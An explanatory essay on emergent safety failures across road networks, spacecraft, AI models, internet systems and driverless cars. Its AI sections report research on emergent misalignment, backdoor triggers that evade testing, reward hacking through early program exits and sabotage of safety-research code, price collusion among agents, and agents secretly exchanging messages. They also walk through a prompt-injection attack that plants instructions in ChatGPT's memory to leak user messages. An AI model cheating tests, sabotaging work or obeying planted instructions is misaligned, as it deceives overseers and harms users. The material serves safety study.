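Harmful behaviour can emerge even from a system simple enough to solve on paper. In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess described an example, now known as Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every journey longer.

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End each morning, either through town A or through town B. The road from Start to A is narrow, and it takes as many minutes as there are cars on it divided by 100. The road from A to End is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order, first the wide one and then the narrow one. Drivers divide evenly between the routes, because if one were slower some of them would switch. Each journey therefore takes:

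2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes

The authorities now open a link from A to B that is so fast it takes no time at all. The first driver to try it goes to A by one narrow road, crosses to B, and continues to End by the other narrow road. The journey takes about 40 minutes, a saving of 25. Other drivers notice and do the same, until all 4,000 use both narrow roads:

4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes

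Everyone now loses 15 minutes a day, and no driver can save time by going back to an old route. A driver who left the narrow road at A and took the wide road to End would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. The drivers would all be better off if they agreed to ignore the link, but each would then have a reason to break the agreement.

Nothing in the network is broken. The old roads carry traffic as they did before, the link works perfectly, and each driver sensibly picks the quickest route. A test of the link alone would show that it takes no time to cross, and a pilot with a few dozen cars would show a saving of about 25 minutes per trip. Both results would be correct under the test conditions, but those conditions include the number of drivers using the link, and that number grows because the link attracts them.

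When travel time rises in proportion to traffic, as it does here, an extra road can never add more than a third to total travel time. Some real cases look like the paradox. In Stuttgart, traffic did not improve after new roads were built in 1969 until the city closed a section of one of them, though other causes probably contributed. Planners could have predicted the problem in the invented network with a few lines of arithmetic if they had calculated travel times for the whole network and accounted for drivers changing routes.

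### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

On 3 December 1999 NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars and turned to enter the atmosphere, and NASA never heard from it again. It was supposed to land on three legs, each with a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over.

Leveson explains in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that engineers knew the sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't describe this and the programmers made no allowance for it. The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. At least one sensor probably signalled a touchdown, and the software stored the signal. At a height of 40 metres, the software began to check for touchdown, found the stored signal and cut the engines.

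The lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second when the engines stopped, and would have hit the ground at about 22, roughly nine times the planned speed (Casani, 2000, *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*). Casani, who chaired the review board, testified that the evidence for this explanation was compelling but that no flight data confirmed it. The lander sent no data during its descent, so other causes remain possible.

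Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who specialises in software safety, considers the loss an accident in which no part failed. The sensors behaved normally for their type, the engines stopped when ordered, and the program followed its written requirements. She examined five losses of spacecraft or their missions and concluded that in most of them the components met their specifications but together caused the loss. For example, the first Ariane 5 rocket exploded in 1996 after its main and backup guidance computers both shut down because of the same unexpected number. Their designers had programmed them to do so, assuming that such an error would come from a random hardware fault and that the other computer would still be working. This resembles the shared cause in the brake example, except that neither computer had broken.

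Casani gave a different account of the lander. He said the software was meant to ignore any signal that arrived before the check began, and that the programmers had not implemented this properly. If so, the program contained an ordinary mistake, and not every part worked. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) helps to reconcile the two accounts. Neither the software requirements nor any of the test plans called for checking that the software was immune to brief false signals. The programmers could therefore satisfy these documents without doing what the designers intended.

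Nobody predicted this behaviour, though testing could have revealed it. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, unfolded the legs in a full-scale test before launch, but the sensors were wired wrongly and gave no signal. Engineers corrected the wiring and did not repeat the test. Spaceflight Now reported that when they tested a similar lander in January 2000, the sensors tripped in four of five attempts. The review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission for NASA, found in *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* that nobody had tested the touchdown software with the lander set up as it would be in flight. The board also criticised the staffing. Many important technical areas had a single engineer, and some people worked 80 hours a week, which left little time to tell colleagues about a quirk in a sensor.

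### Safety as a property of the whole

"Safety is an emergent property that arises when components interact within a larger context," Leveson told the trade magazine Control. Elsewhere, she suggests that security is also emergent, and counts managers and operators among the interacting components. She uses "emergent" in the weak sense, which means that anyone with the right information about the lander could have predicted what it would do.

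If she is right, no component is safe or unsafe in itself. The lander's sensor would have been acceptable on a garage door. Tests can show that a component is reliable, meaning that it does what its specification says, but reliability is a different property from safety. More reliable engines would have shut down just as promptly on the fatal command. Extra sensors can even increase the risk. If each leg independently had a 50% chance of producing a false signal long enough for the software to accept, going from one leg to three would have raised the share of doomed landings from 50% to 87.5%.

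Leveson's claim does not make component tests useless. The calculation for a pair of brakes depends on knowing how often one channel fails. Evidence about a part is stronger when the system is partitioned, because fewer other parts can affect that part. Tests of the lander's legs did reveal the false signal, and the result would have saved the mission if it had reached the people who wrote the software. It is most useful to test how a component affects the parts around it, and then to check what the designers of those parts assumed about it.

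In *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems*, the safety panel of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) goes further, saying that nobody can claim confidence in a complex system's safety without understanding its emergent properties. Taken strictly, this standard is impossible to meet, because no one can show that a list of emergent properties is complete. A more practical requirement is for assessors to look for harmful interactions systematically and explain why those they missed are unlikely to be both frequent and severe. Leveson's method of hazard analysis, which treats safety as a problem of control, is one way to look for these interactions.

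### Abilities that appear with size

In AI, "emergence" first became a common word in a slightly different sense, which compares models of different sizes rather than a whole with its parts. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On tasks such as adding three-digit numbers, scores stayed close to zero until models reached a certain size, then rose suddenly. This worried people who assess safety, because tests of a small model seemed to give no warning of what a larger one could do.

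Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. In arithmetic, a model usually got credit only if the entire answer was right. Suppose a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets an answer of n digits right with probability pⁿ, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply:

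| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all 5 digits right | Chance of getting all 10 digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the arithmetic scores of the GPT-3 family improved smoothly with model size. In a large public collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition models by choosing a harsh enough scoring method.

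This explained many of the graphs well, but it is less reassuring about safety than the word "mirage" suggests, because harm is often all-or-nothing too. Suppose an attack on a company's network takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. An AI system that manages each step 90% of the time will complete the attack in 12% of attempts. At 99% per step, it will complete it in 82%. A smooth improvement in the underlying skill therefore leads to a sudden, serious threat to the company.

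Still, assessors can see the rise coming by measuring how often a model succeeds at each step, so past jumps of this kind could largely have been predicted. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues forecast some jumps in another way. They trained small models further on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without the extra training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

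Both approaches work only if somebody has already thought of the task. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen compare the appearance of new abilities to water freezing at a certain temperature. Their example is GPT-3, which could learn a task from a few demonstrations in its instructions, although its structure was similar to that of earlier models. Partial credit would have helped researchers track this ability once they were looking for it, but would not have given them a reason to look.

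### Misalignment that spreads from narrow training

A stranger result came from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and gets code with an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples concern politics, ethics or AI.

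The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how someone might relieve boredom. On eight questions they had chosen, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi leaders and dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The 20% rate is partly due to the choice of questions, and on a broader set the rate was well under 10%. The rate also varied considerably between models.

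The effect disappeared in two control experiments. In one, the researchers fine-tuned the model on secure code. In the other, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for flawed code to use in a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem. The model seems to have learned something from answers that harmed users who had not asked for flawed code.

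Other researchers soon reproduced the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned smaller models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found patterns of activity inside affected models that were associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. Strengthening the main pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. These results suggest that the original fine-tuning had made an existing character more prominent, which would explain why the bad behaviour was so broad.

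Researchers had not predicted the original result. Before publishing it, Betley's group showed other researchers a long list of possible outcomes, and those researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. The result was also unpredictable in early 2025, because nobody had a theory that could have derived it from the 6,000 examples and GPT-4o's weights. The only way to find out was to train the model and talk to it. Researchers now expect the effect from this kind of training data, but they still can't calculate its rate for a new model in advance.

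A simple test would have caught it, however. After fine-tuning a model to write code, a developer should ask it about things other than code. But this test can miss misalignment that appears only in response to a trigger. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to write insecure code only when a particular word appeared in the request. Without the word, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so an assessor who didn't know the word would have passed it.

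In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a program exit early so that it appears to have passed its tests. Then they trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training, some of which could be cheated in these ways. The model learned to cheat, and other bad behaviour appeared at the same time. When they asked it to work on software for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. Further training on conversations made it look well behaved in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so tests in a chat window would not have shown that it was unsafe to use with tools.

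Kolt and colleagues cite emergent misalignment as a reason to expect failures in different products to be connected. When many companies build on the same model, a defect in it can show up in all their products at once. The same kind of shared cause made a third brake channel almost useless, and a company that uses one copy of a model to check another should allow for both copies failing in the same way.

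### An application that turns on its user

Most people use a model through an application, which may give it tools and a memory. In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described how these could combine in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory*. ChatGPT had a memory that carried facts about a user, such as a preference for short answers, from one conversation to the next. It could also read web pages and show images from the internet. Rehberger used all three features against the owner of the account:

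1. The user asks ChatGPT to look at a web page that contains hidden instructions from an attacker.
2. The model follows the instructions and saves them in its memory.
3. In every later conversation, the memory tells the model to display an image from the attacker's server and to put the user's latest message into the image's web address.
4. The application requests the image, and so sends the attacker everything the user types.

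OpenAI had already added a check on suspicious web addresses to the browser version of ChatGPT, but the attack worked in the Mac application until the company fixed it. Every component except the model did its job. The browser fetched a page, the memory stored something and the application displayed an image. The model followed the attacker's instructions because models can't reliably distinguish the text they are supposed to read from the instructions they are supposed to follow. This weakness was well known by 2024, but the memory made it much more serious because a single visit to a malicious page now affected conversations weeks later.

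Assessors can predict this kind of emergence. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison says that an agent can leak secrets if it has access to private data, reads material that strangers can write, and has a way to send information out. An assessor can look for all three on a diagram of the application without running anything. To confirm the danger, a tester would plant a hostile page, let the agent read it, and watch the outgoing traffic over several conversations. The tester would miss the leak if each conversation started with an empty memory.

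The number of combinations makes testing difficult. An agent with 20 tools has 190 pairs of tools and 1,140 groups of three. Developers can test all of these automatically, but the user may add another tool after the tests end, creating untested combinations.

### Groups of agents

When several agents work together, each becomes part of the others' surroundings. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli put between 24 and 200 copies of a language model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Both members of a pair picked a name from the same list, gaining points if their choices matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a group.

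The groups nevertheless agreed on a single name, usually within about 15 rounds. They also favoured some names over others even when the individual agents did not. An agent with an empty memory might choose between two names about equally often, but groups of the same agents repeatedly settled on the same one. When the researchers added enough agents that always chose a different name, the whole group switched to it.

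A small invented example shows how a group can have a bias that its members appear to lack. Suppose that new agents choose A or B with equal probability, and that agents who have just matched repeat their choice. After a mismatch, those who chose A repeat it 60% of the time, but those who chose B repeat it only 50% of the time. A quarter of the first pairs both choose A, and half are mismatched. In the second round the share choosing A is:

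1/4 + 1/2 × (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 52.5%

The imbalance is tiny, but it grows because agents that meet more As are more likely to match on A. From the even start, about 73% of agents in a large group choose A after ten further rounds, and about 96% after thirty. A tester who examined one new agent would find no preference, because the bias appears only after an agent has experienced a mismatch.

The bias in this example can be predicted from the parts if somebody tests them in the states they will reach when they work together. The agents in Ashery and colleagues' study had longer memories and less regular habits, which makes a calculation harder, but an assessor could still learn from giving a single agent many different histories and recording what it does next. Running the whole group is a more direct test and, with 24 agents choosing letters, takes little compute. Whether a shared preference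 matters for safety depends on what the agents are choosing. It is harmless when they choose letters but would be harmful if they were screening job applicants or approving loans.

Pricing is a less artificial example. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. They told each agent to pursue long-term profit and did not mention cooperation. The agents soon charged more than they would have under normal competition, at the expense of the simulated customers. Small changes in the wording of the instructions considerably affected how much more they charged. Economists had already seen simpler pricing programs do this, so the higher prices were predictable, but their dependence on a few innocuous phrases was not. A test of one agent against a fixed competitor would have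 shown that the agent was good at making money, but not that several such agents would keep prices high together.

These experiments were small. Each group consisted mostly of copies of one model, and the agents could interact only through the channel the researchers provided. Agents outside such experiments may find other channels. METR investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 and found that they had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

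## Unbounded systems

The researchers who put language models into groups chose every member and every channel between them. No one chooses all the computers on the internet or the connections between them, and the people who defend those computers had to consider the consequences decades ago. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and slowed thousands of computers almost to a standstill. The US defence research agency responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center, an emergency team at Carnegie Mellon University.

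In *Survivable Network Systems* (1997), Ellison, Fisher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon distinguished bounded systems from unbounded ones. In a bounded system, one administration controls all the parts and could, at least in theory, identify and describe each of them. A factory's internal network might be an example. In an unbounded system, each participant sees only part of the system, has to trust what its neighbours report, and controls nothing outside its own administrative domain. Their main example was the internet.

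Traditional security tries to keep intruders outside a perimeter, which works only if somebody knows where the perimeter is. Ellison and colleagues proposed aiming instead for survivability, a system's ability to keep doing its essential work on time despite attacks, failures and accidents. For example, a hospital's network survives a security breach if the intruder shuts down billing but surgeons still get their test results.

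Belani, Das and Fisher (2002), in *One-to-One Modeling and Simulation of Unbounded Systems*, restated the definition of an unbounded system as one in which participants have only incomplete or imprecise information about the whole, and nobody can effectively control it centrally. They thought this definition fit the internet, national infrastructure, and most economies and living systems.

Partial knowledge and lack of control usually go together, but they are different problems. Astronomers can see the whole solar system but control none of it. A software company may be able to change every copy of its program overnight without knowing what most customers use it for. An assessor needs someone who knows what there is to assess and has enough control to keep it as it was when it passed.

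### Order without a map

An unbounded system can still behave predictably in some respects. In 1999 Fisher and his colleague Howard Lipson proposed "emergent algorithms" for such systems. These procedures produce a predictable result across a whole network even though each participant communicates with only a limited number of neighbours.

Belani and colleagues illustrate the idea with a method of routing, or choosing paths for messages through a network. Each router keeps a table of how many hops, or steps between routers, it takes to reach every destination. Suppose router A has a route of five hops to some destination, and its neighbour B reports a route of two. A adds one hop for the step to B, gets three, and replaces its old entry. If every router keeps doing this in a stable network, they all end up with the shortest routes without any of them having a map of the network.

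The method depends on neighbours reporting accurate routes. The internet uses a related method to connect its networks, and in April 1997 a small American provider mistakenly announced that it had the best routes to a large part of the internet. Other networks accepted the announcement and passed it on, and a great deal of traffic went to equipment that couldn't deliver it. The routing rules gave predictable results only for participants that followed them competently, and nobody could check every participant.

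### Buildings and cities

The US Army later asked software engineers how to build systems with billions of lines of code. After a year's study, Feiler, Gabriel and colleagues (2006) concluded in *Ultra-Large-Scale Systems* that such systems would resemble cities more than buildings. Two team members, Rick Linger and Tom Longstaff, had also worked on the 1997 report about survivable networks.

Unlike a building, which an architect can specify in advance, a city grows through the decisions of many people who build parts of it for their own purposes. Zoning laws, building codes and shared services keep the result workable, and the city keeps functioning while construction and repairs go on every day. Feiler and colleagues describe the Web in similar terms. Engineers designed its protocols, but nobody designed the Web as a whole.

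It is difficult to make a claim of the form P(v, c), that version v has property P under conditions c, about an ultra-large-scale system. Assessors are used to uncertainty about c, but here v is uncertain too, because different owners run different versions of the same software and nobody's records are completely accurate. Feiler and colleagues expect the system's exact composition to vary from moment to moment, and people to use it in ways its designers did not anticipate. Some requirements become clear only after people start using the system.

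They also expect something to be failing all the time. If a file transfer fails once in a million attempts and people make a million transfers a day, one fails every day on average. But size also makes averages easier to predict, as it did with Weaver's millions of billiard balls.

Scale only partly explains these features, although Feiler and colleagues attribute most of them to it. A modern processor can have tens of billions of transistors, and its maker has a file showing where each one is. By contrast, nobody had a list of the users of left-pad, an 11-line program that added spaces to the beginning of a piece of text. When its author withdrew it from a public library in March 2016 after a dispute, software projects around the world stopped working, because programmers he had never heard of were relying on it.

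The terms "complicated" and "complex" became popular through health policy and management, while "unbounded" comes from network security. Grouping all three joins two literatures that developed separately, and is useful only if "unbounded" means something other than "very complex". In *Beyond the boundaries*, Judge and Elahi distinguish complicated systems from complex ones and treat trouble at boundaries as a difficulty of complex systems. In their midpoint paper for a review of AI that Lloyd's Register Foundation planned to publish in June 2026, Coldicutt and colleagues treat safety as an emergent characteristic rather than a fixed property and want assurance to cover the whole supply chain, but they don't group the three terms.

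### Complex but closed, simple but open

In September 1991 eight people moved into Biosphere 2, a sealed enclosure of glass and steel in the Arizona desert with its own small rainforest, ocean and farm. They planned to live there for two years on what it produced. Over the next 16 months the oxygen in the air fell from about 21% to about 14%, and the project had to pump more in. Microbes in the rich soil were using up the oxygen. The carbon dioxide they gave off should have revealed this, but the building's bare concrete had absorbed much of it.

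Biosphere 2 was complex, since its air depended on interactions among soil, plants, people and concrete that its designers had not worked out. But it was nearly bounded, because although sunlight and electricity came in, no outsiders joined and nobody started using the rainforest for a new purpose.

Belani and colleagues ran a closed simulation of a network of 50,000 routers, adding them one at a time and giving each only local information. The simulation reproduced a real network's lack of central control but not its open membership, because the researchers wrote the rules every router followed, and no router could join with a purpose they hadn't anticipated. They judged the simulation accurate because its output agreed with the routing rules. That agreement is good evidence that the program worked, but weak evidence about how a network that anyone can join would behave.

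E-mail is the opposite case. The rules for passing a message between servers date from 1982 and are short. The sending server gives the sender's and recipient's addresses, then the text. If a company uses e-mail only between its ten offices, an engineer can work out what will happen to any message, and the personnel department has a list of everyone who could send one.

Now the company connects its mail server to the internet. The software handles each message as before, but anyone can write to the staff, and they can use any name because the original email rules don't verify the sender. A thorough test the day before would have given no sign of the fraudulent invoices that start arriving a week later.

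| | Somebody can list the members | Nobody can list the members |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour follows from the parts | A processor | A mail server newly connected to the internet |
| Behaviour depends on interaction | Biosphere 2, a simulated network | Worldwide e-mail, a city |

Openness tends to produce complexity. Once filters began to block junk mail, its senders changed their wording and the makers of filters had to respond, so worldwide e-mail is now complex as well as unbounded. However, complexity and unboundedness need different remedies. Better modelling might have warned the builders of Biosphere 2 about the soil and the concrete, but it cannot give the designers of a mail server a list of everyone who will write to it.

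### Four kinds of openness

A system can be open in its inputs, its participants, its uses or its surroundings, and an assessor should check each of these separately.

An unlimited range of inputs is often harmless. A sorting program could receive infinitely many different lists of numbers, but a mathematician can prove that it will put every one of them in order. The proof relies on a general rule, so nobody needs a complete list of the inputs. No such rule defines the messages a junk mail filter should stop, since people keep inventing new kinds.

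Open participants are harder to deal with because they have their own purposes. A person whose message is blocked may try again. Participants can also learn from a safety measure. For example, if a bank questions every transfer above £1,000, thieves will soon start transferring £990 at a time.

The uses of satellite navigation are open-ended. The US armed forces built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and know exactly how many satellites it has and where they are, but they don't know everything people do with the signals, which now also serve data networks, finance, farming and the emergency services. Judge and Elahi recount a trial in which the lighthouse authorities of the UK and Ireland tested what happens on ships when GPS fails. So many systems depended on it that alarms went off at once and overwhelmed the crews. The consequences of losing GPS had grown as more people found uses for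 it, even though the satellites had not become less reliable.

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had a known workforce and a single purpose, but its surroundings included the sea, and in March 2011 a tsunami led three reactors to melt down. Judge and Elahi stress that investigators thought the operators could and should have foreseen this on a coast prone to tsunamis. A safety assessment should include the dangers already on record, even though nobody can list everything a system's surroundings might do.

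Closing a system in one respect may leave it open in others. A password limits who can use a program but not what they do with it, and a factory fence keeps out strangers but not floods. So it isn't enough to say that access to a system is "restricted" without saying what the restriction covers.

### Automated driving

Driverless cars are open in several of these ways at once. In *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts*, Poddey, Brade and colleagues (2019), who work for the engineering company Bosch, call the public, unstructured surroundings in which these cars operate an "open context". Their title applies "complex" to the system and "open" to its context.

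Makers can try to restore a boundary by defining an operational design domain, a written statement of the conditions a system is intended for. If a driverless taxi is limited to certain streets, speeds and weather, assessors no longer have to consider many situations, such as mountain roads and black ice, as long as the car can detect when those conditions no longer hold and stop safely.

The domain limits the conditions a car drives in but not the events it may encounter, which assessors also have to consider. Even on a permitted street on a dry evening, a mattress may fall off a lorry or a child in a dinosaur costume may run into the road. Pedestrians aren't bound by the company's rules, and some will step in front of a driverless car to see what it does.

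The international standard ISO 21448, which dates from 2022, addresses this problem. It deals with harm that can occur even when nothing has broken, for instance because a camera that works as designed can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
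| Known | The car stops for a pedestrian at a crossing in daylight | The camera misses the white lorry |
| Unknown | An odd situation nobody has considered, which the car would handle well | An odd situation nobody has considered, in which the car would hurt someone |

Developers address known hazards by improving the design or narrowing the domain, and they look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. They have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but they don't have to show that no unknown hazards remain, which would be impossible.

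It may seem impossible to say anything about the size of a category whose contents nobody knows. Statisticians have a partial answer in a method devised by Alan Turing and I. J. Good for breaking codes. Suppose a fleet of test cars records 10,000 unusual events, which engineers sort into types, and 200 of the types have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next unusual event will be of an entirely new type is then roughly:

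200/10,000 = 2%

The reasoning is that types seen only once were new until very recently, so their number shows how quickly new types are still appearing. The figure doesn't measure how dangerous the new types will be. It also assumes that future events will come from the same streets and the same sort of people as past ones, which an open context doesn't guarantee.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed it to pull over in that situation, so the taxi moved off again and dragged her about 20 feet, leaving her with severe injuries.

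Cruise's permit covered the street, the hour and the weather. Pulling over is normally sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. It was dangerous here only because a woman was under the car, which had lost track of her. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle engineer at Carnegie Mellon, argued in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) that one lesson was the need for more than a standard safe manoeuvre in such situations.

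More driving before launch would probably not have exposed the problem. When Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At a constant rate within that range, the chance of driving that far without such a collision is between 61% and 95%.

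Judge and Elahi use the phrase "unknown knowns" for knowledge that exists somewhere but doesn't reach the people making the decisions. The danger in this accident may have been an unknown known. Paramedics know that people get trapped under cars, and a driver who has just run someone over ought to know to look before moving. The exact sequence of events was rare and surprising, but nobody needed to predict it to write a rule against moving until the car had accounted for everyone nearby. The scenario was unknown in the sense of ISO 21448, which depends on what the developers have considered, but they might have considered it if they had asked more people.

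California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, saying the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented information about their safety. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024. Cruise's main American rival, Waymo, kept expanding, and at the start of 2026 was carrying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Waymo had widened its domain in stages, and opened motorway journeys to the public only in November 2025, years after it started on city streets.

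Waymo was still unprepared for the effects of a power cut on 20 December 2025, which put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. The company had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. So many cars asked at once that the answers came late, some cars blocked junctions, and the company suspended its service. A test at a single junction would not have produced the load on remote staff that came from signals failing across a whole district.

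In the same month, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Automated driving in 2026 is a working business, but its developers are still discovering hazards on the road, including some that American learner drivers are taught about.

### Is the boundary only the analyst's choice?

One objection to dividing systems into open and closed is that no real system is completely closed. A strong magnet can disturb even a watch, and analysts decide for themselves where to draw a system's boundary. Judge and Elahi quote the systems scientist Donella Meadows: "There are only boundaries of word, thought, perception, and social agreement". If she is right, whether a system counts as unbounded may depend only on where the analyst stopped looking.

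Analysts draw a system's boundaries to suit the question. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *The AI Safety Paradox* (2026), a literature review, covers mining, energy use and data labelling. Someone testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a bomb can leave these out. Judge and Elahi add that boundaries move over time, as a self-contained system gains connections and becomes part of a larger one.

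An assessor can start from the safety claim and ask whether it would still be true if something outside the system's boundary changed. For example, anyone can use a lift in a railway station, for any reason, and nobody has a list of passengers. But the passengers' weight is the only thing about them that affects whether the cable will hold, and a sensor stops the lift from moving if they are too heavy. The claim that the cable will hold is therefore well protected against changes in who uses the lift and why.

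Outside changes can make one claim about an object false while leaving another true. Judge and Elahi describe how Iran has built more than 600 dams since 1979, which have contributed to water shortages at home and in Iraq. Whether a dam wall can withstand a certain flood doesn't depend on what farmers downstream plant, but whether the dam harms people along the river depends on both those crops and the other dams.

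This answers much of the objection. An analyst who dislikes calling a driverless taxi's surroundings open can draw the boundary around all of San Francisco, so that every pedestrian is inside the system. The company still won't know what the pedestrians are going to do, and still won't be able to stop them. The analyst can choose where the boundary goes, but moving it doesn't change the company's knowledge or control, the two things in the CERT definition.

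The test is limited because an assessor can check a claim only against changes somebody has thought of. This is less of a concern for the lift, because passengers can strain the cable in only a few ways. A driverless taxi reacts to almost everything its cameras pick up, so outside changes can affect it in far more ways, and no sensor can limit them all. Boundedness is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on how many ways outside changes can lead to the harm and whether something blocks them.

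Engineers can also be wrong about the routes. Natanz, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, had a clear physical boundary, and the computers that controlled its centrifuges had no connection to the internet. But staff crossed that boundary every working day, and a malicious program called Stuxnet reached the computers, probably on USB sticks that people carried in. It had damaged centrifuges before security researchers identified it in 2010.

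## Which kind of system is a deployed AI?

A trained network that nobody is using is about as well bounded as a system can be. Its developer has a file containing all its weights (the numbers that training adjusted). Once the developer freezes the weights, the network is a fixed mathematical function. It takes in text and returns a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. A separate program picks one and adds it to the text.

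All this suggests a complicated system, and a very small network is one. Suppose a network compares the readings x and y of two sensors, each of which should be 0 or 1, and computes:

max(0, x + y) − 2 × max(0, x + y − 1)

The result is 1 if the sensors disagree and 0 if they agree, which a tester can confirm by trying all four combinations. Those four tests miss a fault that an engineer can find from the formula, without switching the network on. If a broken sensor reads 2 while the other reads 0, the result is 0, which signals agreement.

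A large language model does much the same kind of arithmetic with billions of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can find out how it responds to one prompt by running it. But a safety claim usually covers every prompt of some kind. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 entries, the number of possible prompts only 20 entries long is:

100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

Nobody can test a large model on every possible input, so a claim about its behaviour on all of them needs a general rule, like the one that lets a mathematician prove that a sorting program works. No one has found such a rule for large models. Feedback makes one harder to find, because each word the model produces becomes part of its next input, so one early word can change everything after it.

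### Ecosystems and compiled programs

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Complex Systems are Hard to Control* (2023) that deep neural networks are complex adaptive systems, like ecosystems and economies. He thought the usual engineering remedies of reliability, modularity and redundancy would not be enough to control them.

Much of the support for this view comes from how developers train networks. Engineers choose the layout, but training changes all the weights together, each in response to the effects of the others. Nobody assigns a function to any particular weight, so an assessor can't separate the parts that prevent harm from the rest, the way aircraft designers can. When experimenters trained a model on flawed code, its answers about politics and boredom changed too, as one would expect from such a system.

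In 2022 Chris Olah, a pioneer of research into how networks compute, instead compared the work to reverse engineering a compiled program. A compiler turns readable code into machine instructions that look meaningless, but a patient expert can still work out what they do. If networks are like that, they are complicated rather than complex, and researchers just haven't finished analyzing them. "Adaptive" is also an awkward word for a frozen network, whose weights no longer change. It fits only in the sense that a model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt.

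The underlying disagreement is about whether a large network has a description short enough for people to understand and accurate enough to predict what it will do in new situations. A compiled program usually has one because somebody wrote it, but training doesn't guarantee that a network has one.

### What researchers have found inside

Olah's comparison was right for a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. They had trained it to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. The network had learned to treat the numbers as angles and combine them with trigonometry. The researchers worked out this method from the weights, then confirmed it by removing parts of the network.

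Researchers have explained only parts of how large models work. In 2024 a team at Anthropic extracted millions of "features" from Claude 3 Sonnet, patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to claim that it was the bridge. A year later, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model represented Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin, and when the researchers substituted California for Texas, it answered Sacramento. They said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Olah co-wrote the paper, but its title is closer to Steinhardt's comparison than to his own.

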